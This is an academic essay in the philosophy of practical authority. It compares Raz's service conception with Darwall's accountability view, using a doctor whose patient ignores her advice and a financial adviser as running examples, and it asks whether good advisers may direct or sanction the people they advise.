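# Can advisers have the authority to direct people and hold them to account?

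## What is the difference between advising, directing and sanctioning?

Practical authority is the power to obligate people to do something by telling them to do it. Parents claim it over children, employers over staff, officers over soldiers, and states over nearly everyone in their territory. Philosophers find it puzzling because adults ordinarily decide for themselves what to do. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities earn the right to direct people by helping them act on reasons they already have. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007) instead ties authority to accountability, holding that a person has authority over others only if they must answer to that person for complying.

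Advisers are a hard case in this dispute. A doctor or financial adviser often knows better than the client what the client has reason to do, and following their advice may be the kind of help Raz has in mind. Yet most people think they may ignore an adviser without having to justify themselves to the adviser. The same difficulty arises for AI systems that advise people about their health or money.

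Suppose a doctor tells a patient with high blood pressure to take a tablet every morning. The patient is a competent adult who understood the doctor, and her condition is not contagious. At the next appointment, the doctor finds out that she has not been taking the tablets.

Ordinary speech doesn't clearly distinguish between several things the doctor might do here. She might give advice, telling the patient why she has reason to take the tablets (they will lower her risk of a stroke) and leaving the decision to her. She might issue a directive, telling the patient to take the tablets and claiming that the patient is now bound to do so because the doctor has told her to. And after the patient has left the tablets in a drawer for a month, the doctor might try to hold her to account by demanding an explanation, blaming her, or penalizing her for not taking them.

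You can rarely tell from the wording alone whether someone is advising, directing or sanctioning. "Take one every morning" could be advice or a directive. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, gives the example of a school guidance counsellor who tells a student "you simply must apply to university". The counsellor may know far more than the student about the matter, and may be right, but the student still has no duty to apply, because guidance counsellors have no authority to direct students, however firmly they speak.

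### Expertise and the right to direct

The counsellor has epistemic authority, which is expertise that gives other people reason to believe what the expert says. Himma observes that an oncologist's diagnosis of cancer gives the patient a reason to believe it, while a sergeant's order to march gives the soldier a reason to march. He argues that neither kind of authority depends on the other. The sergeant need not know better than the soldier whether marching is a good idea, and the oncologist remains an expert on cancer no matter how many patients ignore her recommendations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) makes the same distinction but uses the term "theoretical" instead of "epistemic". Its example is also a doctor's diagnosis.

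Advice is about action as well as belief. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, imagines a man whose doctor has convinced him that he ought to go to the hospital and who is too frightened to go. He believes everything the doctor has told him, but he has not taken her advice. So we cannot show that the patient with the tablets is free just by saying that doctors have authority over belief and officers have authority over action. Whether a doctor's expertise could ever bind her remains open.

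Someone has de facto authority when people obey them as an authority, whether or not they have any right to it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, a state has it when it keeps public order and people generally obey its commands because many of them believe it has the right to rule. A hospital consultant may have a good deal of it if her patients take whatever medicine she gives them without question. Himma makes effectiveness part of practical authority itself, so a person whose orders nobody obeys has no practical authority. That may suit a theory of law, since an unenforced code is hardly a legal system, but it suits the doctor's case badly, because her right to direct patients would then depend on how docile they were. De facto authority is better treated as a fact about what people do, separate from the right to direct them.

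A directive from someone with practical authority is supposed to give a reason to act that depends on who issued it, not on the merits of what it commands. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams describes a parent who tells a child to go to bed and, when the child asks why, replies, "Because I told you to." The parent could have explained why sleep is good, but the reply appeals only to who is speaking. The same order from a stranger would have the same merits, but it would not bind the child.

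The doctor too can say "because I'm your doctor", but this normally works as evidence, since her training makes it likely that the tablets will do the patient good. If she turns out to have read from another patient's file, the patient no longer has that reason to take them. By contrast, Owens points out that wrongheaded orders are often valid, though there are limits to how wrongheaded they can be, and "just obeying orders" does not excuse an atrocity.

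Raz and his followers also hold that directives give preemptive reasons, which replace some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed against them. In Adams's example, a colleague asks a busy employee to come to a meeting. The request gives her a reason to go, but she sets it against the work on her desk, which may well matter more. Then her boss orders her to attend, and she now has an obligation, as an employee, to go even if she is very busy.

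The colleague's request gives the employee a reason to weigh against others, while the boss's instruction replaces her own ranking of the meeting against her routine work. Suppose the colleague will lose her job unless somebody speaks up for her at the meeting. The employee may rightly drop her own work and go because this reason outweighs the others, but a large enough emergency at her desk could outweigh it. The boss's meeting may be trivial, yet the employee must go however much routine work she has, since the boss has already decided how to rank that work against the meeting. A speed limit works the same way in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011), where a driver who treats the limit as preemptive stops trying to work out for himself the fastest speed at which he could safely go.

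A directive can be preemptive without displacing every reason against following it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a manager's directive displaces the thought that some other task would be more efficient, but it may not displace the thought that the task is dangerous or immoral. Adams likewise holds that the boss's order displaces only the employee's employment-related reasons. If her child falls ill during the meeting, she can weigh that as she would have without the order.

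Owens points out that advice, like directives, can lead people to set aside contrary considerations. A patient who follows her doctor's advice because she cannot assess the medical evidence sets aside, for example, what she has read about side effects. Raz concedes this about expert advice. A patient may also have a duty to follow her doctor's advice, because she owes it to her family to stay healthy or because she has promised her insurance company that she will follow it. But that duty does not come from the doctor's declaring that she has one. Owens defines a command as an attempt to put someone under an obligation by communicating the intention to do so, and a doctor makes no such attempt. He calls talk of "doctor's orders" a grumpy metaphor, except where doctor and patient are both in the army.

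Owens thinks the source of the duty also affects who must answer for the act. When a soldier confiscates a car on an officer's orders, the owner should complain to the officer, because responsibility for the confiscation has passed to him. Someone who does what a friend asks cannot pass on responsibility in this way, even if loyalty obliged him to agree. Advice seems closer to the friend's request than to the officer's order, because a patient who takes the tablets her doctor advised has made her own decision, though the doctor shares responsibility for it if the advice was bad.

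The doctor may therefore lack standing, the normative position that entitles a particular person to make a demand, or to respond when it is ignored. Adams gives the example of a passer-by who tells a smoker in the street to stop smoking. A common response is "Just who do you think you are?" The smoker who says this may know that smoking is bad for him and still deny that the passer-by is in a position to order him about. Adams concludes more generally that it is often rational to defer to people who have no standing to demand deference.

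Darwall similarly separates what reason requires of people from what others may demand of them. Reason requires people not to believe things that contradict the consequences of what they know, but nobody has a general right to demand consistency of a stranger. Two people who have agreed to work out a problem together do have that right against each other, which he attributes to their shared undertaking. In the patient's case, "she has every reason to take the tablets" and "the doctor may demand that she take them" are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other.

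### Hobbes on command and counsel

Hobbes covered much of this in the seventeenth century, in chapter 25 of *Leviathan*, which is about counsel. He began by noting that command and counsel are easily confused because both are phrased as "do this". Readers mistake one for the other when they do not ask who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion, and he added that they tend to make whichever mistake suits the conclusion they want.

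Hobbes distinguishes command from counsel by where the reason for acting comes from. A commander says "do this" "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", while a counsellor argues from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes thinks that everyone wills some good to himself, so he infers that a commander has his own benefit in view, while a counsellor at least professes to have the hearer's. He takes his examples from scripture. "Sell all thou hast; give it to the poor" is counsel, because the hearer will have treasure in heaven for it. The instruction to go into the village and fetch an ass is a command, because the only reason for it is that the master wants the ass.

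Command and counsel therefore differ in whether they can oblige. Hobbes says that a man may be obliged to obey a command, for instance because he has covenanted to obey, but cannot be obliged to follow counsel, "because the hurt of not following it is his own". If he covenants to follow it, Hobbes says, the counsel turns into a command. Owens's patient, who has promised her insurer that she will do what her doctor advises, is a problem for this last claim. She owes her obedience to the insurer, and it is hard to see how that makes the doctor her commander. Hobbes's claim is more plausible when someone promises to obey the adviser.

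Hobbes also denies that anyone has a right to be another person's counsellor. He thinks that insisting on advising someone shows a wish to know his plans or to gain something from him. He is nearly as suspicious of advisers who press too hard. He calls exhortation "counsel vehemently pressed", and he suspects that an adviser who exhorts has a personal interest in the outcome. A father or a military leader may exhort freely, but he is then giving a command, softened by encouragement.

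Hobbes argues that someone who asks for advice may not punish the counsellor for it, since by asking he permits the counsellor to say what he thinks best. A sovereign who dislikes what his advisers tell him therefore has no just complaint against them. The commonwealth may, however, punish a subject who advises another to break the law, even if the advice came from ignorance. Hobbes does not discuss whether a counsellor may punish someone for ignoring his advice, but his account leaves little room for this, because if the person who ignores the advice bears the harm, the counsellor has lost nothing he could complain of.

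The test of benefit has held up worst. A parent who sends a child to bed for the child's own good would be giving counsel by that test, although Hobbes lists fathers among those who may command. Modern writers have largely reversed the test. Raz holds that authority exists to serve the people under it, and Adams holds that someone who issues commands for her own benefit, with no thought for her subjects, has no authority over them. Owens also objects that Hobbes's definition of command fails to exclude requests, since a man who asks a friend to help him move house also offers his own wish as the reason. Hobbes's remark about obligation has held up better, and it is the part that applies to the patient. Whether the harm of ignoring the doctor falls only on the patient will depend on the case.

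### Sanctions and withdrawal of service

A sanction is a burden imposed on someone because they failed to comply. Darwall quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that to call an act wrong is to imply that the person ought to suffer for it in some way, "if not by law, by the opinion of his fellow creatures", and failing that by his own conscience. The doctor doesn't control the patient's conscience. For present purposes, other people can sanction the patient by blaming them, formally penalising them, or reporting them to someone who can penalise them.

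A person can express blame without holding an office or following a procedure, but blame presupposes that the person blamed had an obligation. Owens points out that people who fail to do what they have decisive reason to do may seem foolish or irrational, but that nobody blames them unless they were obliged to be more sensible. The doctor can therefore tell her patient that it was foolish to leave the tablets in the drawer, which is criticism and perhaps further advice. If she instead says that the patient has let her down and had better explain herself, she is holding the patient to account, and she needs the standing to do so.

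Formal penalties, such as a fine, a failing grade or a dismissal, depend on a rule that gives somebody the power to impose them. A doctor in ordinary practice has no such power over her patients, but she may be able to report them to someone who has. If a patient drives a bus for a living, the doctor might tell his employer about the tablets he takes, and the employer might suspend him. The doctor would not have imposed the penalty herself, and separate rules govern whether she may disclose such a thing. She is using the employer to sanction the patient if she writes to make him sorry, but she is giving a warning if she writes because the passengers are in danger, even if he loses just as much by it.

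Withdrawal, meaning the ending or refusal of a service, can look exactly like a penalty. Suppose the doctor calls off an operation because the patient's untreated high blood pressure makes it too dangerous. The patient loses something she wanted because she did not take the tablets, but the doctor is not punishing her for disobedience. If the doctor instead struck her off the list to teach her a lesson, that would be a penalty. A fair way to tell the two apart is to ask what the doctor would have done if the patient had taken every tablet and they had not worked. The doctor would still have called off the operation, but would have had no reason to strike her off the list.

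Himma uses a much wider notion of sanction, which would blur this line. He counts any detriment, however mild, that is reasonably likely to serve the authority's ends at least minimally, whether or not anyone meant it to deter. This breadth helps his main thesis that only orders backed by a sanction are authoritative. His evidence comes partly from the retorts people make to someone who oversteps: "or what?", "make me", "you're not the boss of me". He argues that these all deny that the speaker is able or permitted to enforce the order. That is a natural reading of "make me", but a less natural one of the smoker's "just who do you think you are?", which would be just as apt if the passer-by were twice the smoker's size. The retorts show that people connect orders with enforcement, but not that enforcement makes an order binding.

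### Authority and justified force

A right to use force against someone is not the same as authority over them. Star and Delmas quote an example of Raz's in which he knocks out people with dangerous diseases and locks them up to protect the public. He is justified in doing so in the circumstances, but he exercises no authority over them because he has not asked them to do anything. Exercising authority means appealing to people to comply and invoking a duty to obey. An official who ordered the same people to stay indoors and claimed that they now had a duty to do so would be claiming authority, and would need a further justification for that claim beyond the one for locking them up. Star and Delmas add that one can approve of what a local government does in an epidemic without concluding that the government is legitimate.

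The right to direct someone also does not settle whether one may force them to comply. Owens notes that a parent may have every right to tell a child to stay at home, but that whether the parent may bar the door is a further question. Darwall applies the point to legal sanctions. He thinks that putting people on notice of a legitimate sanction is a way of holding them responsible for complying with the law, and that this differs in kind from coercing them, even where the coercion is justified. Accountability means being answerable to someone who may demand an explanation, assign blame or impose a sanction, and the power to make a person suffer does not create that relationship. So if the patient had an infectious disease, and health officers had good grounds for confining her, it would not follow that her doctor's advice had been a directive, or that she had owed the doctor an account of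 herself.

Raz wrote that an account of authority must explain both how subjecting one's will to another's could be justified and what normative standing a demand to do so could have. His own test, the normal justification thesis, is whether people would comply better with their own reasons by accepting someone's directives as binding. It doesn't cover whether they must answer to that person afterwards, whereas Darwall's definition of practical authority includes that requirement. They therefore differ over whether a right to direct someone, so that being told is itself binding, requires a right to hold that person to account for not complying. If it does, the next question is whether advisers such as the patient's doctor lack the right to hold people to account, and therefore the right to direct them.

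## How could helping someone act on their own reasons give a person authority over them?

Raz builds the service conception from a few ideas. He calls the account thin and grants that many readers have found it implausible. He starts from the reasons people have whether or not anyone gives them orders, such as the patient's reason to take her blood-pressure tablets.

Kirby (2017) points out in *The Service Conception* that Raz treats reasons as facts. So the patient has her reason even if she thinks high blood pressure is harmless. Her reasons can also concern other people's good. If she drives a bus, for example, she has reason to avoid a stroke for her passengers' sake. Serving people's reasons is therefore different from giving them what they want, or even what is best for them.

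### From the subject's reasons to the right to direct

According to Raz's dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people they direct and that bear on the situation at hand. A doctor who chooses a tablet because its manufacturer pays her breaks this requirement, even if the tablet works. An authority may sometimes serve those reasons indirectly, by acting on other considerations. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, mentions considerations that arise from the needs of bureaucracies. For example, a tax office might set a filing date that suits its clerks, because taxpayers have reason to want an office that functions.

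Many people, including the patient's neighbours, might conscientiously try to serve her reasons, so the dependence thesis cannot settle who has authority over her. Raz settles that mainly with the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, one person normally has authority over another if "the alleged subject is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by accepting that person's directives as binding, and trying to follow them, than by trying to follow the reasons directly. These reasons don't include the directives themselves. If they did, anyone could pass the test just by issuing orders, since people who accept orders as binding comply with them better than people who don't.

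To pass the test, a doctor only has to be a better guide for a particular patient than that patient's own judgment. A patient who is herself a heart specialist might do worse by deferring to the same doctor.

Raz calls this the normal way to establish authority, and Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, explains "normal" by comparing authority with advice. Suppose a woman will be hurt if her friend ignores her advice. If the advice is harmless, the friend may have good reason to take it just to spare her feelings. But people normally take advice because it is likely to be sound. Similarly, people may accept an authority to identify with a group. Raz thinks this can be a proper ground, but a secondary one, because trusting an authority means trusting it to do its job well.

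Passing the test is not strictly necessary for authority. Kirby describes marginal cases in which the subjects' consent or respect can be enough to legitimate a regime that would otherwise fall just short. Passing the test is also not sufficient, because the independence condition must hold too. Placani notes that Raz conceded in 2010 that even the two together do not always establish legitimacy, because other moral considerations may count. Raz can use that concession to resist unwelcome results, but each time he needs to explain what the missing consideration is.

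### Why a directive should replace the subject's own reasoning

An invented example shows why Raz thinks directives should be preemptive. A client faces a long series of financial decisions, each with one correct answer given her aims. On her own she decides correctly 60% of the time, while her adviser is right 80% of the time. If she always follows him, she will also be right 80% of the time. If she instead acts on her own judgment in a random quarter of the cases, she will be right in 60% of those cases and 80% of the rest, or 75% overall.

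The client would probably overrule the adviser when his recommendation seemed wrong to her. She would then be relying on her own judgment about matters on which his is better. She might also make the mistake of counting some reasons twice. For example, if the adviser has already taken a fund's high fees into account and still recommends it, she counts the fees again when she weighs them against his recommendation.

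Placani compares preemption with the legal doctrine of *res judicata*, under which the parties to a case cannot reopen it once a competent court has decided it. Raz calls the part of a directive that displaces other reasons an exclusionary reason, which prevails over them "not by weight but by kind". The client who treats her adviser's word this way will follow him even in the 20% of cases where he is wrong. She accepts this because she can't tell in advance which cases those are.

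Himma denies that she needs to go so far. He argues that if people can get the benefits of someone's judgment by giving it great weight, they should do that and keep the right to decide for themselves. He allows for exceptions, such as an adviser who is infallible and sincere, or a patient who knows she cannot assess what her doctor tells her and would risk a disastrous mistake by trying. But he thinks many people are not in that position, such as patients with cancer or AIDS who check their doctors' recommendations against recent research. Their main doctor is often a generalist who cannot keep up with every field, so Himma thinks they are prudent to check, even if they should usually accept the recommendation.

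If every decision is between two options and the client's mistakes are independent of the adviser's, then given the client's figures, he will be right in about 73% of their disagreements. Overruling him improves her decisions only if she can pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half the time. If she cannot, she does best never to overrule him, and giving his view great weight leads to the same choices as treating it as preemptive. If she can, Himma is right that she should use her own judgment in those cases, though a follower of Raz would say that the adviser has no authority over them to begin with. Himma accepts that how often people can competently second-guess an authority is an empirical question, which he does not claim to settle.

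He also points out that people speed, litter and park illegally, which they could not do if they treated the law as preemptive. This is weaker evidence, because people who park illegally may be making a mistake, or the parking rule may have no authority over them. Himma also grants that Raz is not trying to describe how people behave. In *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024), Himma argues that deliberation never requires exclusionary reasons. The case in which great weight and preemption produce the same choices gives him some support. Raz's defenders can answer that a client who leaves every question open must keep reconsidering, and each time she may talk herself out of good guidance.

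### Authority over some matters and not others

The averages in the example don't show something the client may well know about herself. Suppose a fifth of her decisions depend on her own tolerance for risk, such as how large a loss she could live with. She is a much better judge of this than the adviser. The figures might then break down as follows.

| Decisions | Share of all decisions | Client right | Adviser right |
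|---|---|---|---|
| Her tolerance for risk | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| Everything else | 80% | 52.5% | 85% |
| All decisions | 100% | 60% | 80% |

If she decides the questions about risk herself and follows the adviser on everything else, she will be right 86% of the time, compared with 80% if she follows him on everything. Under the normal justification thesis, the adviser is therefore a candidate for authority over the choice of funds but not over how much risk she takes.

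On Raz's account, authority can cover some matters and some people but not others. In passages that Himma quotes, Raz holds that even reasonably just states claim more authority than they have under his test, and he therefore denies that people have a general obligation to obey the law. Similarly, a doctor might have authority over the dose of a medicine but not over whether a slightly longer life is worth the side effects.

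The independence condition also excludes from authority any matter where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Suppose an adviser could predict better than a client which career would suit her. Raz thinks people partly shape their own lives, and even what is valuable in them, by choosing their projects and relationships. It may therefore be better for her to choose a career herself, even if she chooses worse. Percentages of correct decisions cannot represent this, because they don't measure how much it matters who decides.

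Placani illustrates the condition with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who doesn't care about slides loses nothing by leaving the question to the board. The condition might not hold for a member if deciding the question were an important exercise of their autonomy. Most questions people ask doctors and financial advisers are more important to decide for oneself than a rule about slides, but less important than the choice of a career. Few people would feel they had lost control of their lives if a doctor chose between two similar tablets for them, but many would if she decided whether they should have an operation that might leave them unable to work.

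Raz also needs to show that people can accept any authority at all without giving up their autonomy. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts Raz's view with that of Robert Wolff, an anarchist philosopher who held that authority necessarily clashes with the duty to be morally autonomous. Raz doesn't dispute the importance Wolff gives autonomy, but replies that people exercise their own judgment when they decide whose directives to follow. Gur argues that even if this reply succeeds, the tension remains, because one aspect of autonomy gives way to another. The client still chooses whom to trust with her savings, but no longer chooses which funds to buy. Gur's argument seems right, and it makes the independence condition more important to Raz's case, since Raz needs that condition to rule out exchanges that sacrifice too much autonomy.

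### Can people know who has authority over them?

Raz also requires that an authority's subjects be able to know that it meets the conditions. Otherwise they would follow the right person only by luck, so authority would be an unreliable way for them to act on their reasons. They don't need to have inquired, but a reasonable inquiry would have to give them the answer. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on how much is at stake, so a patient should check a surgeon's record more carefully than a pharmacist's advice about cough syrup.

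Kirby asks whether the subject must also believe that the conditions hold, and finds passages in Raz that support each answer. Suppose the patient left her tablets in the drawer because she wrongly thought her doctor was a quack. If authority depends on belief, her doctor had no authority over her, and patients can escape a good doctor's authority by being unreasonable. If it doesn't, someone she sincerely distrusts could have authority over her. Kirby argues that Raz needs the belief requirement to show that people under authority still rely on their own judgment. But Raz also defends perfectionist government, which promotes true ideas of the good life even among citizens who reject them, and Kirby thinks Raz can defend this only without the requirement. This matters for advisers because people who ignore advice often doubt it.

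Placani doubts that people can meet even the weaker requirement. She relies partly on Raz's own distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to act on the assumption that it is true, which a person can do without believing it. The normal justification thesis is about what happens when people accept directives as binding. Placani argues that it can therefore give the client a reason to act as if her adviser were a legitimate authority, but no reason to believe that he is one.

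Raz's best answer is that his conditions are what make an authority legitimate. If meeting them makes an adviser an authority, then evidence that he meets them, such as his record with other clients, is evidence that he is an authority, as well as evidence that it would be useful to assume so. But this answer works only if the conditions are sufficient, and Raz admits that they sometimes aren't. Placani's objection is therefore stronger as a doubt about whether usefulness is enough to create authority than as a doubt about what people can know.

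She also objects that people may be unable to compare the value of acting correctly with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz concedes that the two are sometimes incommensurable, and that it is then undetermined whether a person is subject to authority. He can say that nobody can know of an authority in such cases, so there isn't one. This keeps his account consistent but narrows it, perhaps considerably in medicine. A patient choosing between harsh treatment and a shorter time at home weighs how well each choice would turn out, but it also matters a great deal that the choice is hers.

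Placani's remaining complaint is that Raz never fully explains what he means by "right reason". She argues that people would have to know what right reason requires in order to test an authority, and they turned to the authority because they didn't know. In many cases, though, they can test it without knowing. A patient who couldn't choose a dose herself can still find out whether a doctor's patients have fewer strokes than other people with the same condition. According to Kirby, Raz also allows that people may properly come to recognise an authority by reflecting on particular events, without being able to say exactly what persuaded them. But a record is useful only where people agree on how to score it. The 80% figure in the invented example depends on somebody being able to mark the client's decisions as correct or incorrect. If the client thinks it wrong to profit from tobacco and the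 adviser thinks that only returns matter, Placani's complaint stands, because no record will show which of them is the better guide.

### Why good advisers seem to qualify

The adviser in the example does well on all these conditions for choosing funds. He bases his recommendations on the client's own aims, and she would decide correctly far more often if she treated his recommendations as binding. She doesn't mind who picks the funds, and she can check his record. If the service conception is correct, he seems to have authority over her choice of funds, although most people would say she is free to choose differently.

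In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz himself compares following an authority to taking advice or using technical devices. He writes that people who do any of these remain ultimately self-reliant, because they judge for themselves that they should do it. This is a good reply to the view that obedience is always servile, but it leaves unclear what an authority has that a reliable adviser or instrument lacks.

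Part of the difference lies in what the speaker claims. An adviser who says "I'd buy the cheaper fund, but it's your money" does not claim that the client has a duty to obey him, so on Raz's view he exercises no authority, however good his judgment is. This covers the ordinary adviser, who leaves the decision with the client, but not one who oversteps. Suppose the adviser tells her to buy the cheaper fund and adds that she is now bound to do so because he told her to. He now claims that she has a duty to obey him, and his track record is as good as before, so the normal justification thesis appears to support him.

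Raz also holds that a legitimate authority can turn what a person merely had sufficient reason to do into her duty, and that she in some sense owes this duty to the authority. The client would therefore owe it to her adviser to buy the fund. She already had good reason to buy it, but it is much harder to see how his skill could give her a duty to him. Darwall has used a financial expert in a counterexample to the normal justification thesis, and Raz has replied. McBride (2011) analyses their exchange in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. The political philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone is a boss because he is an expert.

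### Being right and having a right to command

Himma's main objection is that even far better judgment gives nobody a right to rule. He argues that even if a patient is justified in treating her doctor's word as preemptive, the doctor does not gain a right to rule her, and she does not acquire a moral duty to comply. She has adopted a policy for her own use, and she can have excellent reasons for it without giving the doctor any claim on her.

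He also argues that the normal justification thesis would justify far too much. If right reason required people to abstain from some private sexual act, a state that always tracked right reason would have authority to forbid it. The thesis also wouldn't limit how the state enforced its laws, since punishing illegal parking with death would not make the state any worse at identifying what people have reason to do.

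Tucker (2012), in *The Limits of Razian Authority*, replies that the service conception limits what an authority may regulate, although Raz set out these limits "reluctantly and equivocally". The independence condition is one such limit. If it is more important for adults to run their own intimate lives than to run them correctly, a state has no authority over those lives, even if it never makes a mistake. Himma's targets are mostly works from the 1980s, and he reads the normal justification thesis as if it could establish legitimacy alone, so Tucker's reply answers the complaint about private life. It helps less with the parking case, because the independence condition limits the matters on which an authority may direct people, not how it may punish them. Raz would do better to respond to that case by saying that he never offered a theory of punishment, and that the right to direct people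 does not include a right to punish them by any means whatever.

Himma also imagines two countries whose officials treat the people they rule differently. In Coercia, the officials are infallible and enact exactly what right reason requires, but they think their subjects belong to an inferior race and ignore everything they say. The subjects hate them and would overthrow them if they could. In Consentia, the citizens elect officials who listen to them carefully but whose judgment is no better than the citizens' own. By the normal justification thesis, Coercia's government is legitimate, but the thesis doesn't settle whether Consentia's is. Himma thinks both results are wrong.

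Tucker finds this kind of objection harder to answer. He discusses the version by the philosopher Scott Hershovitz, who argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, because it doesn't rule out the legitimacy of rational and expert dictators. A limit on subject matter doesn't exclude such rulers, because they might govern only matters where getting the right answer counts most. Their rule seems wrong because nobody gave them the job or can object to how they do it.

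The same problem arises on a smaller scale for advisers. Suppose the patient's neighbour is a better heart specialist than the patient's doctor. The patient has never consulted her, but the neighbour orders her to take her tablets. The patient would do well to listen, but it is hard to believe that the neighbour has authority over her. Raz reports that some critics think political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. They could say that the patient has no such bond with her neighbour. Raz cannot easily say that the neighbour lacks authority because the patient never agreed to it, since he gives consent only a marginal role. He could appeal to the independence condition, but the patient may not mind who chooses her tablets.

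Himma imagines someone who knows infallibly what morality requires and always directs people to do exactly that, but who has no other claim to authority. People ought to do everything this person tells them to do, but only because morality already requires it, not because the person said so. If perfect judgment can't make someone's word binding in itself, a doctor's merely good judgment seems even less likely to.

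Raz replies to arguments of this kind that authorities sometimes do change what people ought to do, as when a government settles which side of the road to drive on. Nobody had a reason to prefer the right-hand side until the government chose it and other drivers complied. Himma answers that someone who drives on the wrong side does wrong by endangering other people, not by disobeying the government. Even if Raz is right, his reply gives little support to the claim that advisers have authority. A doctor who tells a patient to take a tablet is not coordinating the patient with anyone else, and the patient's reasons to take it are the same as before.

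Himma's infallible director is an imperfect test, because morality already binds the people in his example, whereas the patient at first has only a good reason to look after herself. A follower of Raz could also point out that reliable advice makes a practical difference, since people often don't know what they ought to do until someone reliable tells them. But an accurate blood-pressure monitor makes the same kind of difference, and nobody has a duty to obey a monitor. The doctor's reliability explains why the patient should believe her and would be foolish not to take the tablets, but Raz also has to explain why the patient would owe the doctor obedience.

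Himma thinks that punishment requires still more. If someone else's child steals from you, the child has broken an obligation owed to you, but it would ordinarily be wrong for you to punish the child. On the traditional view, which Himma follows, the child's parents may do so because the child owes them obedience. A doctor would therefore need more than a good record, and more even than a complaint of her own, before she could penalise a patient for disobeying her.

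## Does a right to direct require standing to hold to account?

Darwall thinks the right to direct people and the right to hold them to account belong to a single relation. On this view, a doctor who may not demand an explanation from a patient never had the right to direct that patient.

Darwall gives the example of a man standing on your foot. You could give him a reason to move by showing him that you are in pain. That reason would apply to anyone who could end the pain, and a grimace might be enough to convey it. Or you could demand that he get off. He can sensibly accept the demand as a reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make it, and then he must also accept that you may complain if he doesn't move. Darwall calls this second kind of reason second-personal, because it exists only if someone with standing can address a demand to the person it applies to. When a doctor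 explains that tablets prevent strokes, she is doing something more like pointing out the pain, because her patient would have the same reason to take them if the information had come from a leaflet.

Darwall defines practical authority, valid demands, responsibility to someone and second-personal reasons in terms of one another. You have practical authority over someone if she has a second-personal reason to comply with your valid demands and is responsible to you for complying. A demand is valid if you have the authority to make it. She is responsible to you if you have the authority to make valid demands of her, and a second-personal reason is the reason that a valid demand gives her. When a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, either all four notions apply or none of them does. Star and Delmas remark that these definitions sound quite circular, and that Darwall celebrates the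 circularity instead of apologising for it.

Applied to the patient and her tablets, his argument against Raz runs roughly as follows:

1. If the doctor has practical authority over the patient, she can make valid demands that give the patient second-personal reasons to comply.
2. If the patient has second-personal reasons to comply with the doctor's demands, she is responsible to the doctor for complying.
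3. Nobody can establish authority, valid demands, second-personal reasons or responsibility to someone from premises that involve none of these notions.
4. Raz's test involves none of them, because it asks only whether deferring to the doctor would help the patient act on her own reasons.
5. So the doctor cannot acquire practical authority over the patient just by passing Raz's test.

Darwall accepts an exception to the fourth premise. The reasons that an authority helps people act on may already be duties for which they must answer to others. Raz's test may then give the right result, but Darwall thinks this is only because people were already accountable for those duties.

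Most of the argument depends on the third premise, which the definitions don't establish. We also define "debt", "debtor" and "creditor" in terms of one another, yet we can show that Ann owes Ben £50 by showing that he lent it to her and she hasn't paid it back. Darwall could answer that loans create debts only because people are already answerable for what they borrow, which is a principle from inside the circle. But Raz could offer the normal justification thesis as the same sort of principle, one that connects ordinary facts about whose guidance works with who has authority. To reject the thesis, Darwall needs to show that it connects authority with the wrong facts.

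### Reasons of the wrong kind

He takes his argument for this from P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Some philosophers defend blame and punishment by pointing to their good effects. Strawson objected that good effects are not the right sort of reason for these practices as we understand them. Suppose a hospital blamed a nurse for a mistake she didn't make, and the other nurses became more careful as a result. The benefit would have given the hospital a reason to blame her, but it would not show that she was to blame.

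Darwall thinks Raz makes the same mistake about authority. In *From the Second Person*, an interview with Marshall, he says that Raz fails to distinguish whether it would be desirable to treat someone as having authority from whether that person has it. The patient might have fewer strokes if she treated her doctor like a commanding officer, but Darwall, like Himma, would deny that this gives the doctor a right over her.

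Darwall also thinks that bare threats give the wrong kind of reason. Suppose the sergeant sees that the private is about to disobey, and threatens him with a detention that she has no authority to impose. Her threat may still give him a reason to do the push-ups, but he loses that reason if he finds a way to escape detention. An order is supposed to give him a reason to do them whether or not he can escape detention.

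These are good arguments against anyone who infers that the doctor has authority from the fact that the patient would benefit from acting as if she did. Raz's defenders deny that he makes this inference. They can appeal to his general view of reasons, which Star and Delmas explain with the speed limit. Drivers comply better with their reasons in the long run if they treat the posted limit as authoritative. For Raz, this fact makes the limit a genuine reason to drive no faster, so drivers don't have to pretend that it is one. Similarly, someone who needs to catch a train has a genuine reason to walk to the station, because that is how she will catch it.

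The reply seems right about reasons, and it weakens Darwall's charge considerably, but it explains duty less well. If the traveller stays in bed, she will miss her train and her friends may think her foolish, but no one could demand that she get up.

Raz's defenders add that Darwall has not shown that reasons of this sort can never make people accountable. The patient who drives a bus must answer to her passengers for driving safely, and if following her doctor's guidance is the best way to do so, she may be to blame for ignoring it. So reasons that satisfy Raz's test can bring accountability. But it doesn't follow that she must answer to her doctor as well as to the passengers she put at risk.

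### Are there preemptive reasons without accountability?

Darwall agrees with Raz that authoritative directives create preemptive reasons. But in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he argues that they do so only because genuine authority makes people accountable for complying. Star and Delmas quote his slogan, "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable".

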